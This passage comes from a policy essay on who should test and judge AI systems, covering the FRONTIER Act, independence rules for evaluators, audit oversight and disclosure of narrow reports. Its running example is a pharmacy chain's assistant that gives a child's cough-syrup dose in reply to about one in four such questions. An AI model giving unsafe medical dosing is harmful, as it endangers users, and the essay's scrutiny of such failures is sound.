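A bill in Congress could turn some of this into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced, provides for federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment, and its full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs the bill. But Duball described Congress as at an impasse at the end of September, with President Trump still opposed to federal legislation.

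Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

### Who should produce the evidence and who should judge it

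When one organisation writes the tests, runs them and decides whether the result is good enough, nobody else can notice that the tests were too easy. This is the main objection to schemes like AIUC's, and it applies to non-profits too, since METR both gathers and judges evidence about Anthropic. The argument for combining the jobs is that the people who ran a test usually know best what it missed. The assessor at the pharmacy chain found the missing millilitres by moving between the failed replies and the settings file, which would have taken much longer if the work had been split between two firms under separate contracts.

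A second assessor can check the work without taking it over. At the pharmacy chain, an outsider could rescore 100 of the 1,140 replies from the raw text and ask why the tester chose those questions. Brundage and colleagues want a similar check for the whole industry, provided by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. AIUC could then keep writing its own standard, but auditors would no longer depend on AIUC alone for permission to work.

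The government could also do the assessing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. It also points out that developers could release a model if the federal AI testing agency missed the deadline for the framework's mandatory test, so the test would constrain them only to the extent that the agency had enough staff. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise and speed. Government assessment is more convincing for five developers than for thousands of companies like the pharmacy chain.

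Opinions also differ on what makes an assessor independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Their organisations should not belong to a developer or have other significant business with it, and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. They should have full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access.

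Desai puts more weight on professional qualifications. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before the work starts, apply defined criteria, and submit to independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. She also warns about evaluators who helped design the controls they are judging.

Each proposal suits the people making it. The rule against other significant business could exclude an audit firm that also sells SOC 2 and ISO work to the developer, and an accreditation requirement could exclude a small non-profit that is excellent at testing models. Both concerns are legitimate, though, and an assessor could meet both sets of conditions.

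Neither fully deals with repeat business. A fixed fee doesn't depend on the findings, but an assessor who hopes to return next year knows that a harsh report may lose the contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and new ways of paying for audits. For example, the pharmacy chain's insurer could choose the assessor and add the cost to the premium. It would want to know about faults, though it might care less about those that never lead to a claim.

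The accord settles none of this, and its critics doubt that a voluntary document could. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, as Duball reports. Londono (2026) defends the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as "in many ways a positive step", but acknowledges that it leaves questions unanswered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start. There is a reasonable case for beginning without a law, because methods of testing AI are changing quickly and a legal definition of a qualified assessor could soon be out of date. These changes don't prevent anyone from publishing who did the assessment, what they examined and who paid.

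Disclosure matters most when a report is narrow and favourable. In an example from Desai, a developer hires a firm for a limited review, the firm reports good results, and customers take them as an endorsement of the whole system. The pharmacy chain could do the same without saying anything false. It could commission a test of questions about tablets, on which the assistant fails 0.8% of the time, and announce that an independent assessor had confirmed its low error rate. A parent asking about a child's cough syrup would not know that the assistant gives a dose in reply to one in four such questions.

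Narrow reports are still useful, since no assessor can examine everything and a small, well-defined result is easier to check than a broad one. The assessor can help keep readers from mistaking a narrow report for a verdict on the whole assistant by putting the scope in the title, such as "Test of replies about tablets, English website, March".
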